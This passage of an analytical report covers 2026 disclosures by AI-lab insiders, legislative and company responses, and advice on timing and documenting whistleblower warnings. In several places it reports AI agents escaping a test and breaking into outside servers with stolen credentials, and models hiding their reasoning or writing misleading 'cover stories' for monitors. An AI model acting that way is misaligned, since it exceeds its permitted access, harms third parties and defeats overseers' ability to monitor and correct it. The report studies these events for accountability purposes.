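The post drew more than 100 million views within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). A view only means that the post appeared on someone's screen, and there are no comparable figures for the earlier insiders. Still, Coxon soon appeared on national television, and dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action. Solender lists their ideas, including a compulsory "kill switch", a special session of Congress, a select committee on AI and a ban on superintelligence.

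Most of this was talk. The House had four working days left before the November elections, and its Republican leaders showed no urgency. Many Democrats described the matter as one for 2027. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced their proposed ban that month, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), but it has not become law. New York City moved faster on a smaller scale. Its council speaker asked Coxon to testify on 5 October about a package of AI bills, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

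Senator John Thune told Reuters in July, well before Coxon's post, that he was already working on a bill that would let federal regulators block models posing a catastrophic risk. The News International also credits the post with uniting Thune and Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar behind that bill, but this overstates the post's influence, though it may have made Cruz keener to talk about the bill on television.

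Anthropic's reply was mild. It said it had some of the industry's strongest safeguards and had always been open about "unprecedented risks", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. A company that already agrees AI is dangerous can't easily accuse an insider of spreading a false narrative, as Twitter and Meta did. But that agreement also leaves later insiders with no denial to disprove, and disproving a denial is one of the main ways disclosures build on each other.

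Others responded sceptically within about a week. A Fox News column, *AI extinction warnings dominate headlines after ex-Anthropic employee’s viral post* (2026), mocked the "tidal wave" of coverage and asked why worried companies didn't slow down on their own. President Trump said he had no concerns about AI. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel argued that Coxon had feared AI long before he joined either company, and that a network of like-minded activists had helped plan the publicity (*Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, 2026).

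If Goertzel is right, outsiders can learn less from Coxon's alarm than it seemed, because it didn't come from what he saw inside a lab. But planning a warning is not evidence that it is false. Haugen prepared her disclosure at least as carefully, and Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares to make his.

### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, between 28 September and 1 October 2026, judging by two reports. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) covered the news on 1 October, and CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* quotes OpenAI's statement of 9 October that it had parted ways with them "last week". Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, wrote that the company "said on Friday that it fired"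 them, which readers could easily take to mean that it dismissed them on Friday 9 October. OpenAI publicly defended the dismissals that day, a day after the three had posted a letter about their treatment.

OpenAI said an investigation found violations of its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company reportedly checked the dismissed employees' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety group Redwood Research (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). Some of the information at issue reportedly concerned the design of OpenAI's infrastructure, which a company has ordinary reasons to keep secret.

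The three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders, and each tells a different story:

- Korbak said his managers objected to how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate one of the break-ins. He was the company's technical contact for that investigation and said that talking to METR was his job.
- Balesni was arranging a commitment among AI companies to keep their models' reasoning readable. He said he was told that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.
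- Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had left available to her, and had reported it within minutes.

The last two accounts come from Koch (2026), *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, which was written by supporters of AI whistleblowers. Without the messages, outsiders can't tell which side is right. It is also unclear whether the three count as insiders making a disclosure. They say they were doing assigned work, while OpenAI says they broke its rules, but neither side says they revealed a particular danger to the public. Their letter about the dismissals is a clearer case of disclosure than anything they reportedly did before it.

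Casar accused OpenAI of firing apparent whistleblowers as soon as the news broke. On 29 October he and 19 other House Democrats wrote to its chief executive, Sam Altman, asking him to promise not to dismiss people who share safety information and to answer 11 sets of questions by 13 November. The letter was not legally binding, and the dismissed researchers probably have little legal protection. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer quoted in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), said he knew of no law that protects disclosures to private safety groups.

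### Anonymous fears about unreleased models

Some people still spoke after the dismissals. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published on 24 November, cited more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

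Some of the claims are fairly specific. According to the sources, the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. But the sources gave no names, and readers had no test results to examine. Many people talked, but nobody put their name to a document. That is consistent with the October dismissals having made staff more cautious, but also with staff simply discussing commercially secret products.

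OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. Neither company disputed the central worry in its reply. Both described steps they had already taken, so the replies don't show that the article changed anything.

### Which disclosures moved anyone

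The disclosures differ in what they gave outsiders to act on.

| Disclosure | What the insiders offered | Clearest response |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, 2024 | The terms of an exit agreement | OpenAI backed down |
| "Right to Warn", June 2024 | A complaint about confidentiality agreements, with 13 signatures | Possibly a bill eleven months later |
| Resignations, February 2026 | General warnings | Little beyond news coverage |
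| Staff letter, July 2026 | A request for ways to slow development, with over 1,300 signatures | May have contributed to limited training pauses |
| Coxon, September 2026 | An account of what staff believe, confirmed by colleagues | Calls for action from dozens of members of Congress |
| Dismissed researchers, October 2026 | Their own account of the dismissals | A letter from 20 House Democrats |
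| Anonymous staff, November 2026 | Descriptions of unreleased models | Statements from both companies |

General warnings drew the most attention, but the clearest change in a company's conduct followed Kokotajlo's narrow complaint about a contract. A company can withdraw a clause, and reporters can check whether it has. Nobody can act on a warning that AI might kill everyone without first deciding what to do. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* (Forlini, 2026) criticised Coxon for not saying what that should be. Members of Congress instead proposed whatever measures they already favoured.

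However, even a specific warning can fail to get results. According to Casar's letter, which cites the *New York Times*, two OpenAI employees told executives months before the July break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives answered that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. The employees' warning was much more precise than Coxon's, but it achieved nothing at first. Releasing Kokotajlo from his promise caused OpenAI some embarrassment at most, whereas better monitoring would have delayed its products.

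A later test supported the employees' ignored warning. In late October, OpenAI said that its new monitors, run on a replay of the July incident, flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. Legislators then cited the warning, complaining that OpenAI had left it out of its reply to an earlier letter from Casar. The accumulation view expects an internal warning to work this way, although a break-in, rather than another insider, made people care about this one.

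The number of insiders seems to have mattered very little. If Reuters is right that Coxon drew a broader response than previous statements by staff, his resignation alone achieved more in Congress than a letter with 1,300 signatures had two months before. A young man giving up a fortune because he thinks everyone might die makes a more interesting story than a letter asking for technical tools.

### Lawful risks and unlawful break-ins

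No general US law forbids a company from training a model that its own researchers consider dangerous, so Coxon's post gave regulators no violation to investigate. Legislators can change the law, but they don't have to. This helps explain why his warning led to many proposals but little action.

But existing laws may cover the break-ins, in which OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials to enter another company's servers, though it's unclear how those laws apply when a machine does this unprompted. At about the time of the dismissals, California's attorney general sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena as part of an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks. The FTC also opened an inquiry into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. There is no sign that either action grew out of Coxon's post or the treatment of the three researchers. The FTC inquiry may matter more in the end than all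 the statements made in Congress that September, because it can lead to binding orders.

Insiders' disclosures may also carry more legal weight once a company is publicly traded. Nolan notes that companies going public must disclose their risks to investors, perhaps including existential ones, and Anthropic has since listed its shares. If a company told investors that it had these dangers under control while its senior researchers believed the opposite, the researchers' posts could become evidence that it had misled investors. A company that described the dangers frankly would be much safer from such a claim, even if the description was frightening.

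Insiders have some leverage that doesn't depend on the law, because AI companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers and would be badly hurt by losing many of them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026), an International Business Times summary of an Axios report, gives the example of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who dropped plans to put another $25 million into politics. Facebook's moderators and Wells Fargo's branch staff never had this bargaining power. But it belongs mainly to current employees, so a researcher who resigns in protest gives most of it up.

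### Concern that was already rising

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI disclosed its part only after Hugging Face announced the breach. More cases followed, involving a German-language wiki, an Australian government health site and US government websites. By 1 October, OpenAI had alerted more than 100 organisations to misbehaviour by its agents.

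These incidents are the strongest reason to doubt that insiders caused the growing response. Stanciuc (2026), in *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that in August, a month before Coxon resigned, 51 House Democrats signed letters to OpenAI and Anthropic about the escapes and called for hearings. Marks pointed to the break-ins when he backed Coxon, and Coxon spoke on television of "hard proof that we don't know how to control them". The researchers who resigned in February could offer no such proof.

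The public was also worried by then. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October, found that 64 per cent of US adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8 per cent thought development was too slow. A September Quinnipiac poll, cited in Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026), found that 73 per cent of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

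Neither poll shows how much concern rose during the year or why, because each was taken only once. People can also think AI is moving too fast because they fear for their jobs. But with 73 per cent already concerned, a smaller public reaction to the next insider's disclosure could mean that people had accepted the warning rather than stopped listening.

Coxon's message was already familiar to specialists. Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher saw a 5 per cent chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad, and 10 per cent when asked specifically about losing control of advanced systems. Hubinger's estimate four years later was only a little higher. Evidently, an old claim can get a huge new response if something has since made it believable.

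Corroboration from inside Anthropic is the other leading explanation, and The News International prefers it. It probably helped, especially because Hubinger still worked there and held a senior post. But senior employees signed the July letter too, so corroboration can't explain the difference by itself. The break-ins, the colleagues' support, the approaching elections and Coxon's memorable phrasing all coincided in one week, and their effects can't be measured separately.

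### What so short a series can show

The response to warnings about AI has not declined steadily, at least in attention and in statements from Congress. Coxon spoke after the people who resigned in February and had at least as large an audience.

It gives much weaker support to the idea that responses are growing. Coxon's disclosure is the fifth of the seven in the table. If order made no difference, the largest response would fall fifth or later three times in seven, or 43 per cent of the time. A single large response late in a short series is therefore close to what chance would produce, even before allowing for the break-ins.

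Fifty-one House Democrats signed the August letters and only 20 signed the one in October, but this is weak evidence of fatigue because the letters differed in subject and timing. The August letters concerned attacks on other companies, while the October letter mainly concerned a disputed dismissal. It also went out five days before an election, when most members were campaigning.

One reaction to Coxon does sound weary. A senior House Democrat told Solender anonymously that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The lawmaker had evidently heard such predictions before and come to discount them, which could reflect fatigue or a judgment that the predictions are wrong. The same lawmaker still supported a select committee on AI.

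The series also hasn't run long enough to show what happens after a peak. September 2026 looks like the "alarmed discovery" stage of Downs's issue-attention cycle, when any warning gets a strong response. The November report came eleven weeks after Coxon's post, so a weak reaction to it would be little evidence of whether the alarm will last.

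## What the evidence implies for timing, ordering and documenting a warning

An employee of an AI company who has decided to raise a concern must still choose when to speak, whom to tell first and what to bring. Advice on these choices is well supported where several kinds of evidence agree, plausible where it has a good rationale but little direct evidence, and guesswork where nobody has tested it.

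### Choosing a moment

Big unrelated news takes attention away from a disclosure. Nyhan's work on presidential scandals and the German study of politicians under investigation both suggest this, so there is good support for advising an insider who wants press coverage to avoid the week of an election or a disaster. The advice has limited use, though, because nobody can foresee most disasters, and a regulator can read a complaint in any week.

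Warning people shortly before a decision, such as a vote or a model's release, is a plausible way to get action, because those who accept the warning can act on it straight away. In 2007, Congress gave the FDA new safety powers in a drug bill that it had to pass that month anyway. By contrast, Coxon's warning reached the House when it had four working days left before the elections, and most of what followed was talk. But these examples are few, and it is easy to pick out the helpful deadlines afterwards.

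Waiting also risks letting the harm happen first, and the nearer the harm is, the greater that risk. Suppose a harm will eventually happen unless somebody steps in, and a warning today has a 20 per cent chance of preventing it. Waiting a month for a committee vote would raise that to 30 per cent, provided the harm hasn't happened by then. If *h* is the chance that it happens during the month, waiting prevents the harm with probability 0.30 × (1 − *h*), which is above 0.20 only if *h* is below one-third. Waiting for a quieter news week might raise the chance only to 22 per cent, and then waiting makes sense only if the chance of the harm happening in the meantime is below about 9 per cent.

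These percentages are invented, and an insider's guess about how much better timing would help will be little more reliable. The calculation also leaves out harm that builds up every day, and the risk that the insider gets fired and loses access to evidence. An insider who waits may also miss a legal deadline. The Signals Network's *The Tech Worker Handbook*, a 2021 guide from a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers, warns that US reward programmes have time limits ranging from several months to several years after the incident.

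An insider who thinks harm is near can avoid most of this dilemma by immediately telling the people who can stop it and delaying only the newspaper story.

### When the predicted harm does not arrive

Some warnings give a date by which harm is expected, and if nothing has happened by then, people may ignore the next warning. Researchers have studied this mostly in weather forecasting. The US National Weather Service's false-alarm ratio for tornadoes, the share of tornado warnings that no tornado follows, is about three in four.

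Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in parts of the country with different false-alarm ratios. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, they estimated 12 to 29 per cent more deaths and 14 to 32 per cent more injuries, other things being equal. The effect is large, but casualty figures don't measure what people did when they heard the warning.

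Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, surveyed people within a month of a tornado warning in their area. Those in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have taken shelter or done anything else to protect themselves. But respondents seemed unaware of how often the warnings were false alarms. On a scale from 1 to 10, 65 per cent rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2, although the ratio was above half in most areas. People are unlikely to lose faith in warnings because of failures they haven't noticed, so some other difference between the counties may explain part of the result.

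Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such link in four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take protective action. The false alarm ratio in respondents' counties averaged about 87 per cent, so perhaps too few of them lived where warnings were usually accurate for an effect to show up. Overall, false alarms plausibly weaken the response to later warnings, but the effect looks much milder than in the fable of the boy who cried wolf.

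Experiments give clearer advice on how to word a warning. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, had participants decide whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and a computer's advice. Slightly reducing false alarms made no significant difference to whether participants followed the advice. Adding the probability of a freeze made them follow the advice more and make better decisions.

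Being wrong also reduces trust more than changing one's mind does. In Burgeno and Joslyn's *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users’ Trust* (2023), 398 students advised schools on whether to close, using snow forecasts issued two days and one day ahead. They trusted inaccurate forecasts less, though the drop was smaller when the forecasts included a probability. Revised forecasts unexpectedly raised trust. In the researchers' earlier experiments, revisions had lowered trust, but by less than errors did.

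Su, Burgeno and Joslyn (2021), in *The Effects of Consistency among Simultaneous Forecasts on Weather-Related Decisions*, showed 349 students forecasts from two sources at once. Trust averaged 3.51 on a scale from 1 to 6 when a forecast proved accurate and 2.40 when it didn't, but disagreement between the sources made no significant difference. Insiders who give different odds of a disaster may therefore lose less trust by admitting that they disagree than by agreeing on one number that turns out wrong.

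On 12 September 2026, according to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that large numbers of AI agents acting together might seize control of the internet within six to twelve months if companies didn't put more time into safeguards. His warning wasn't an unauthorised disclosure, but the public may not distinguish between the two. If that hasn't happened by September 2027, critics can call the warning a false alarm, even though he said "might" and attached a condition.

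Kokotajlo faced a similar difficulty after leaving OpenAI, when he co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress with a year in its title. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* describes a later update with a longer timeline. If the snow experiments are a guide, postponing the date before it arrived damaged trust less than defending it until it passed would have.

Good evidence supports giving a probability and revising it openly in weather forecasts, and the practice could plausibly work for AI warnings too. An uneventful 2027 would not disprove Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10 per cent chance within a decade, but nobody can check that estimate soon. An insider could add a smaller, checkable prediction, such as a 60 per cent chance of another escape from a test within six months if monitoring stays as it is. We can only guess whether getting the small prediction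 right would make people believe the large one.

A more basic weakness of the comparison with weather is that a warning about AI may prevent the harm it predicts, while taking shelter doesn't stop a tornado. People can see afterwards whether a tornado warning was right, but a warning that leads an AI company to fix the problem looks just like a false alarm. This is a good reason to state the condition as prominently as the date. Trainor and colleagues' respondents also distinguished between alarms with and without a good reason, so an insider should put the reasons on record before the outcome is known.

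### Whom to tell first

Support groups mostly recommend a similar order for contacting people. AI Now Institute's *Join us and Whistleblower Aid on March 25th!* (2021), a notice for a technology workers' seminar, puts the SEC first, then Congress, then journalists. The Signals Network recommends talking to a lawyer before any of them, since discussing company matters with a lawyer doesn't breach a nondisclosure agreement.

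| Recipient | What telling them protects | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | The chance of a quick repair, and proof that the company knew | Surprise, because the company can cut off access to files or seek a court order against disclosure |
| A regulator | Often the insider's identity, and their job where the law covers the report | Control, because the SEC may do nothing and the insider can't take over its case |
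| Legislators | Momentum, because they can hold hearings and press a slow regulator | Some secrecy, because an office may not have to keep a source's name confidential |
| The press | Visibility, which makes quiet retaliation harder | Usually further access to evidence, and possibly the chance to bring a qui tam suit |

The main argument for this order is that the later steps are harder to undo. An insider can still go to a newspaper after reporting to the SEC, but can't go back to gathering evidence quietly after appearing on the front page. Going to the regulator before the press is well supported where the conduct may break the law, although the support comes from how the legal protections work rather than from any comparison of results.

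There is a plausible case for telling managers first. Doing so can establish what the company knew, and callers to the British advice line thought regulators were less likely to ignore a concern that the caller had already raised elsewhere. The Signals Network suggests approaching a manager who can fix the problem, because central hotlines mostly pass cases on. But if managers are likely to destroy evidence, or the harm is days away, an insider has good reason to tell the regulator at the same time or earlier.

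An internal report also gives the company a chance to reach the government before the whistleblower does. The US Justice Department now pays cash rewards for tips on criminal fraud. In Law360's *Racing Against Whistleblowers Could Cost Companies*, experts said this could push companies to investigate hastily and report themselves first. The government might then learn of the problem sooner, but it would hear the company's version first.

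The usual order makes much less sense for a danger that breaks no law, because the regulator may have no case and the strongest protections may not apply. Kokotajlo got OpenAI to back down through press coverage, and only legislators can forbid something that is currently legal. Such an insider should plausibly approach legislators and the press earlier, but would have less protection in doing so. The Signals Network's guide predates recent state laws on AI, so a lawyer would need to check what those laws cover.

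Experienced people disagree about whether to go public. Tom Devine, a lawyer at the Government Accountability Project, which represents whistleblowers, advises staying unnoticed at the company for as long as possible. Ifeoma Ozoma says that going on the record was her best protection, because any retaliation would be public too. Both can be right, since a whistleblower may need to stay unnoticed while gathering evidence and can go public once they have it.

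### One large release or several small ones

Suppose an engineer at an AI company listed on the stock exchange has three findings:

- **The test:** an unreleased model hid its reasoning from the people monitoring it.
- **The email:** an executive refused to improve the monitoring because it would delay a launch.
- **The statement:** the company later told investors that it monitored all its models effectively.

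Even if audiences tire of repeated disclosures, a single release is better only if they tire quickly enough, because findings released together take space from one another. Suppose each finding would draw 10 units of attention on its own, and each new release draws 30 per cent less than the one before. Three separate releases then draw 10 + 7 + 4.9 = 21.9 units. If, in a single release, the second finding gets half as much attention as the main one and the third gets half as much as the second, the total is 10 + 5 + 2.5 = 17.5, so separate releases do better. But if each new release drew 60 per cent less than the one before, separate releases would total 10 + 4 + 1.6 = 15.6, and the single release would do better. For insider disclosures, nobody has measured how quickly attention falls from one release to the next or from one finding to the next within a release.

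If the effects of disclosures accumulate, the engineer has a reason to hold some evidence back. She could publish the test, wait for the company to insist that its monitoring works, and then publish the email, which would make the company's claim look dishonest. This may fail with AI companies because they often admit that their products are dangerous. Long gaps are also risky because pressure fades between releases, as in the threshold example.

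If content and legal powers decide the outcome, the combination of evidence matters, but the number of releases hardly does. The email alone shows a lawful business decision, and the statement alone looks like ordinary promotion. Together they suggest that the company misled investors, and the test helps to show why the statement was false.

| If this view is right | What to publish | What to lead with |
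|---|---|---|
| Repetition wears the response out | One release, unless the findings would badly crowd each other out | The strongest finding |
| Disclosures add up | Several releases, close together | The test, with the email held until the company replies |
| Content and legal powers decide | Either, as long as the SEC gets the email and the statement together | The possible lie to investors |

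The three views lead to different advice mainly about disclosure to the public. On all three, a regulator should get all the findings at once, with an explanation of how they fit together. The failures over Madoff and Wells Fargo, where officials read related warnings separately, are good evidence for this.

An insider can give a regulator a full account without sending every file. According to the Signals Network, many officials won't read more than a page of an initial complaint, so it should include a one-page summary, only the most important documents and suggestions about where to find more. The group similarly advises insiders approaching Congress to keep the first contact brief and says they needn't "dump it all at once". That advice is about getting a busy office interested, so it is weak support for spreading publicity over months.

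How to divide the public release remains guesswork. Haugen's staged release is the best-known success, but she had so many other advantages that we can't credit the staging. Holding back the test to increase its impact would also be hard to defend if the model could cause serious harm in the meantime.

### What to put on record

There is good evidence for keeping records as events happen. The New Mexico judge's findings against Meta relied far more on internal documents than on Béjar's testimony, and a dated warning can prove what managers knew. The Signals Network recommends noting the dates of the conduct, of each attempt to raise it and of any retaliation. Mary Inman, a whistleblower lawyer quoted in its guide, adds that notes made at a lawyer's direction are arguably protected from disclosure, but notes made as part of the job probably aren't.

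Written warnings may now matter more to prosecutors as well. *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the US attorney general told prosecutors in a memo to consider whether a company's records allow a reliable account of the decisions and warnings around its use of AI. The memo creates no new legal duty and requires no particular form of record-keeping, but a company that received a written warning and can't produce it may have to explain why.

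There is also good evidence that a disclosure should describe specific acts. The engineer could write that on 3 March an executive rejected the monitoring team's request of 27 February, that the company told investors on 10 April that its monitoring was effective, and that the team's records contain both the request and the rejection. An investigator can ask for those records by date, whereas nobody can check a claim that management doesn't take safety seriously.

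There is good evidence that naming the legal duty a company may have broken helps to secure penalties, since an agency can act only within its powers. It probably helps in Congress too, and the Signals Network recommends identifying the relevant federal laws before first approaching Congress. If no law applies, the insider can name the missing power, as Graham did when he explained how little the FDA could do about Vioxx. That advice is plausible for AI, though it rests on a few cases.

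Independent corroboration makes a claim more believable and can protect the people who make it. Devine says it is hard to discredit 40 people, or even 10. But 40 signatures add little evidence if all the signers relied on the same document. For the engineer's claim, one colleague on another team who independently saw the monitoring fail could add more. Approaching that colleague is risky, because they might tell managers.

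Finally, an insider who isn't the first to speak should begin by briefly stating what is new. For example, the insider could say that earlier insiders described weak monitoring and that these documents show who refused to fix it. This gives an editor a reason to run the story and makes it harder for the company to dismiss it as "previously reported", as Meta did with Wynn-Williams's book. Nobody has tested this, but it is plausible and takes little effort.

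### Legal limits on taking documents

A worker who exposes wrongdoing doesn't gain a general right to copy the company's files. According to the Signals Network, when an employee has removed documents improperly, US courts consider how the employee got them, who saw them, what they contained and why the employee took them. Courts also consider the company's confidentiality policy and whether the employee could have got the material without breaking it.

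An engineer who keeps three relevant pages she received through her work, and gives them only to a regulator, is in a fairly strong position, but her position is very weak if she downloads a shared drive containing model code and passes it to friends, even if it contains the same pages. Inman's advice is to "use a scalpel, not a hatchet". One of her clients got into trouble for downloading an entire database, and another faced criminal charges for stealing a boss's password.

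Even a worker's own notes can cause problems. Margaret Mitchell, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, reportedly used an automated script to retrieve notes about alleged discrimination from her work email. Google fired her in February 2021 and accused her of taking confidential documents.

Insiders need to be careful with messages between a company and its lawyers, because passing them on can force the insider's own lawyers, or the government's, off the case. Secret recordings are also risky, since the guide lists 15 states, including California and Washington, that require everyone's consent at least in some circumstances. It is often safer to write down which documents exist and where they are, so that an investigator can demand them. For AI workers, this also avoids copying technical secrets that have nothing to do with the complaint.

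### Looking like a campaign

An insider who follows all this advice may look like part of a publicity campaign. Goertzel accused Coxon of this. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that warnings of extinction can also advertise the technology's power. Jones (2026) complains in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* that Coxon offered no evidence and that journalists seldom asked for any.

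The charge has some force against a general warning, because people who can't check the claim have to judge the person making it. It has much less force against a dated email, which means the same thing whether or not a publicist helped release it. So the best protection is plausibly to plan the evidence more carefully than the publicity. Insiders can also disclose who helped, who paid and whether they themselves stand to gain. Devine notes that a reward makes it easier to smear a whistleblower, and company shares could do the same.

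Careful planning can't entirely remove the suspicion that a disclosure is a campaign, because using a lawyer, choosing a date and arranging interviews are, in a sense, campaigning. An insider with strong documents can accept that suspicion, but one who has only an opinion may do better with a plain statement and no publicist.

### Waiting too long for proof

An insider can also wait too long, improving the evidence until the warning comes too late to matter. Ozoma advises insiders to say only what they can prove "200%", which someone worried about a future disaster could take as a reason never to speak.

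The snow experiment shows why waiting for certainty is a mistake when the harm is serious. Participants lost 2 points if they closed a school, and 6 if they kept it open and heavy snow fell. Closing was therefore the better choice whenever the chance of heavy snow was above one in three, although about two-thirds of closures near that threshold would be unnecessary. If the loss from a precaution is a hundredth of the harm it prevents, the precaution is worth taking at a 1 per cent chance of harm, and 99 in 100 warnings at that level will look like false alarms. LeClerc and Joslyn found that people made worse decisions when the false-alarm rate was very high, but also when it was very low, probably because advice that seldom gives a false alarm also misses real freezes.

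This doesn't justify announcing every fear. Simmons and Sutter estimated that false alarms and warning times had about equal effects on casualties, and concluded that forecasters couldn't save lives simply by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to reduce false alarms. AI insiders may face a similar trade-off, and better information about the risk would help them avoid it.

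Ozoma's standard works well for past events, but possible future events are better described with a probability. The engineer can prove today that the model hid its reasoning in one test. In the same complaint, she can estimate a 5 per cent chance of a serious escape this year and revise that figure as she learns more.

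## Should reporting channels be designed around repeated disclosures?

A reporting channel should connect reports about the same problem, but it should not require a certain number of reports before anyone investigates. This advice applies whether or not officials tire of hearing about a firm, and the evidence that they do is weak.

The case for designing reporting channels around repeated disclosures is mostly practical. An agency can't stop the public from losing interest, but it can decide how its staff file, read and answer reports. Officials missed the pattern at Madoff's firm and at Wells Fargo partly because related complaints sat with different teams or in different computer systems, which is fairly cheap to fix.

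Designing channels around repeated disclosures may lead staff to treat repetition as a sign of importance, even though one well-documented report can outweigh many vague ones. A rule that counts reports also rewards anyone who can file many of them, and matching and counting reports leaves staff less time to investigate.

### How often organisations have a second whistleblower

Beri and Baker designed their dataset to help governments set up a whistleblower office for AI. They drew 30 cases at random from lists kept by the Government Accountability Project and Wikipedia, then spent 90 minutes to three hours researching each. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries.

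At least 67 per cent of the cases involved an organisation that had already had a whistleblower, and in at least 53 per cent, another came forward later. At most 10 per cent involved an organisation with no other known whistleblower. An AI office should therefore expect many of its reports to concern firms that have been reported to it before.

These figures don't mean that two-thirds of organisations have had more than one whistleblower. Suppose 80 organisations have one whistleblower each and 20 have five each. Only a fifth of the organisations have more than one, but 80 of the 180 cases, or 44 per cent, follow an earlier one at the same organisation. The organisations in the sample were also very large, with a median of about 38,000 employees, so they had more potential whistleblowers than most AI labs, which are smaller.

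The whistleblowers tended to move outwards. Half made their first report to somebody outside the organisation, but at least 83 per cent made their last one outside. At least 10 of the 15 who began inside must therefore have ended up outside. Between 57 and 67 per cent suffered retaliation, and in at least 40 per cent of cases a doubt that anyone would act had discouraged the whistleblower from reporting. (The ranges reflect cases where Beri and Baker couldn't find out.)

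The sample is biased towards successful, famous cases, so it leaves out workers whose managers quietly fixed the problem. It would show people giving up on internal channels even if those channels usually worked. Nearly three-quarters of the cases are American, and the latest predates the disclosures from AI labs. The dataset provides better evidence that an office will receive repeated disclosures about the same firms than it does about how often internal reporting fails.

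### Whether a busy hotline is a bad sign

The Wells Fargo case raised the question of whether many internal reports mean that a firm has many problems or that its staff trust the hotline. To find out which is more common, Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 listed US companies, using data from a firm that runs hotlines. They found that companies with more reports went on to have fewer and smaller government fines and major lawsuits.

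CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018) gives figures from an earlier version of the study. When a company's use of its hotline was one standard deviation higher, it had 3.9 per cent fewer pending lawsuits the next year and paid 8.9 per cent less in settlements. Over three years, the differences were 6.9 and 20.4 per cent. Stubben and Welch found no sign that busier hotlines led to more reports to regulators.

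The researchers think the reports help managers fix problems early. That is plausible, but good managers may encourage reports and also avoid lawsuits for other reasons. In the earlier version of the study, companies used their hotlines less if they had weaker governance or accounts with signs of earnings manipulation. The study controls for some differences between companies, but others could still explain the result.

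The result is also an average, so it is a poor guide to any one firm. At Wells Fargo, the reassuring explanation for 700 complaints was badly misleading. A regulator who sees a high number of reports should read them, rather than penalise the firm for the number or accept it as proof of a healthy culture.

### Linking reports

If an office links its files, staff who receive a new report also see earlier ones about the same firm, people or problem. One worker might report that a model escaped from a test, and another might tell a different agency that managers had cut the team watching for escapes. Either report could look minor alone. Linking is the best-supported design here, because two regulators were demonstrably hurt by not doing it.

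Grouping reports only by firm would be crude. In Stubben and Welch's data, 54.9 per cent of reports concerned personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination, 8.1 per cent concerned workplace safety and only 0.7 per cent concerned accounting. In a file of 1,000 reports with that mix, the seven about accounting would be easy to overlook. Staff should therefore also link reports by problem, which would help them notice the same failure at two companies.

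An old file can also mislead the person who opens it, much as an earlier review reassured the OCC about Wells Fargo's hotline. To avoid this, one employee could rate a new report and record the rating before opening the file of earlier ones. This takes more time, but it keeps an earlier dismissal from deciding in advance how the new report is judged.

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive takes a riskier approach by permitting national laws that let authorities close a repetitive report if it adds no meaningful new information to one they have already dealt with. Some rule like this is necessary when two people can send the SEC thousands of tips each. But it relies on somebody having understood the earlier report, and the SEC investigators who looked into Madoff in 2005 did not understand the one they had received.

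Linked files are also a security risk, because one leak could expose everyone who has reported the same firm. An office can reduce the risk by storing names separately from allegations and letting very few people see both.

### Deadlines for a reply

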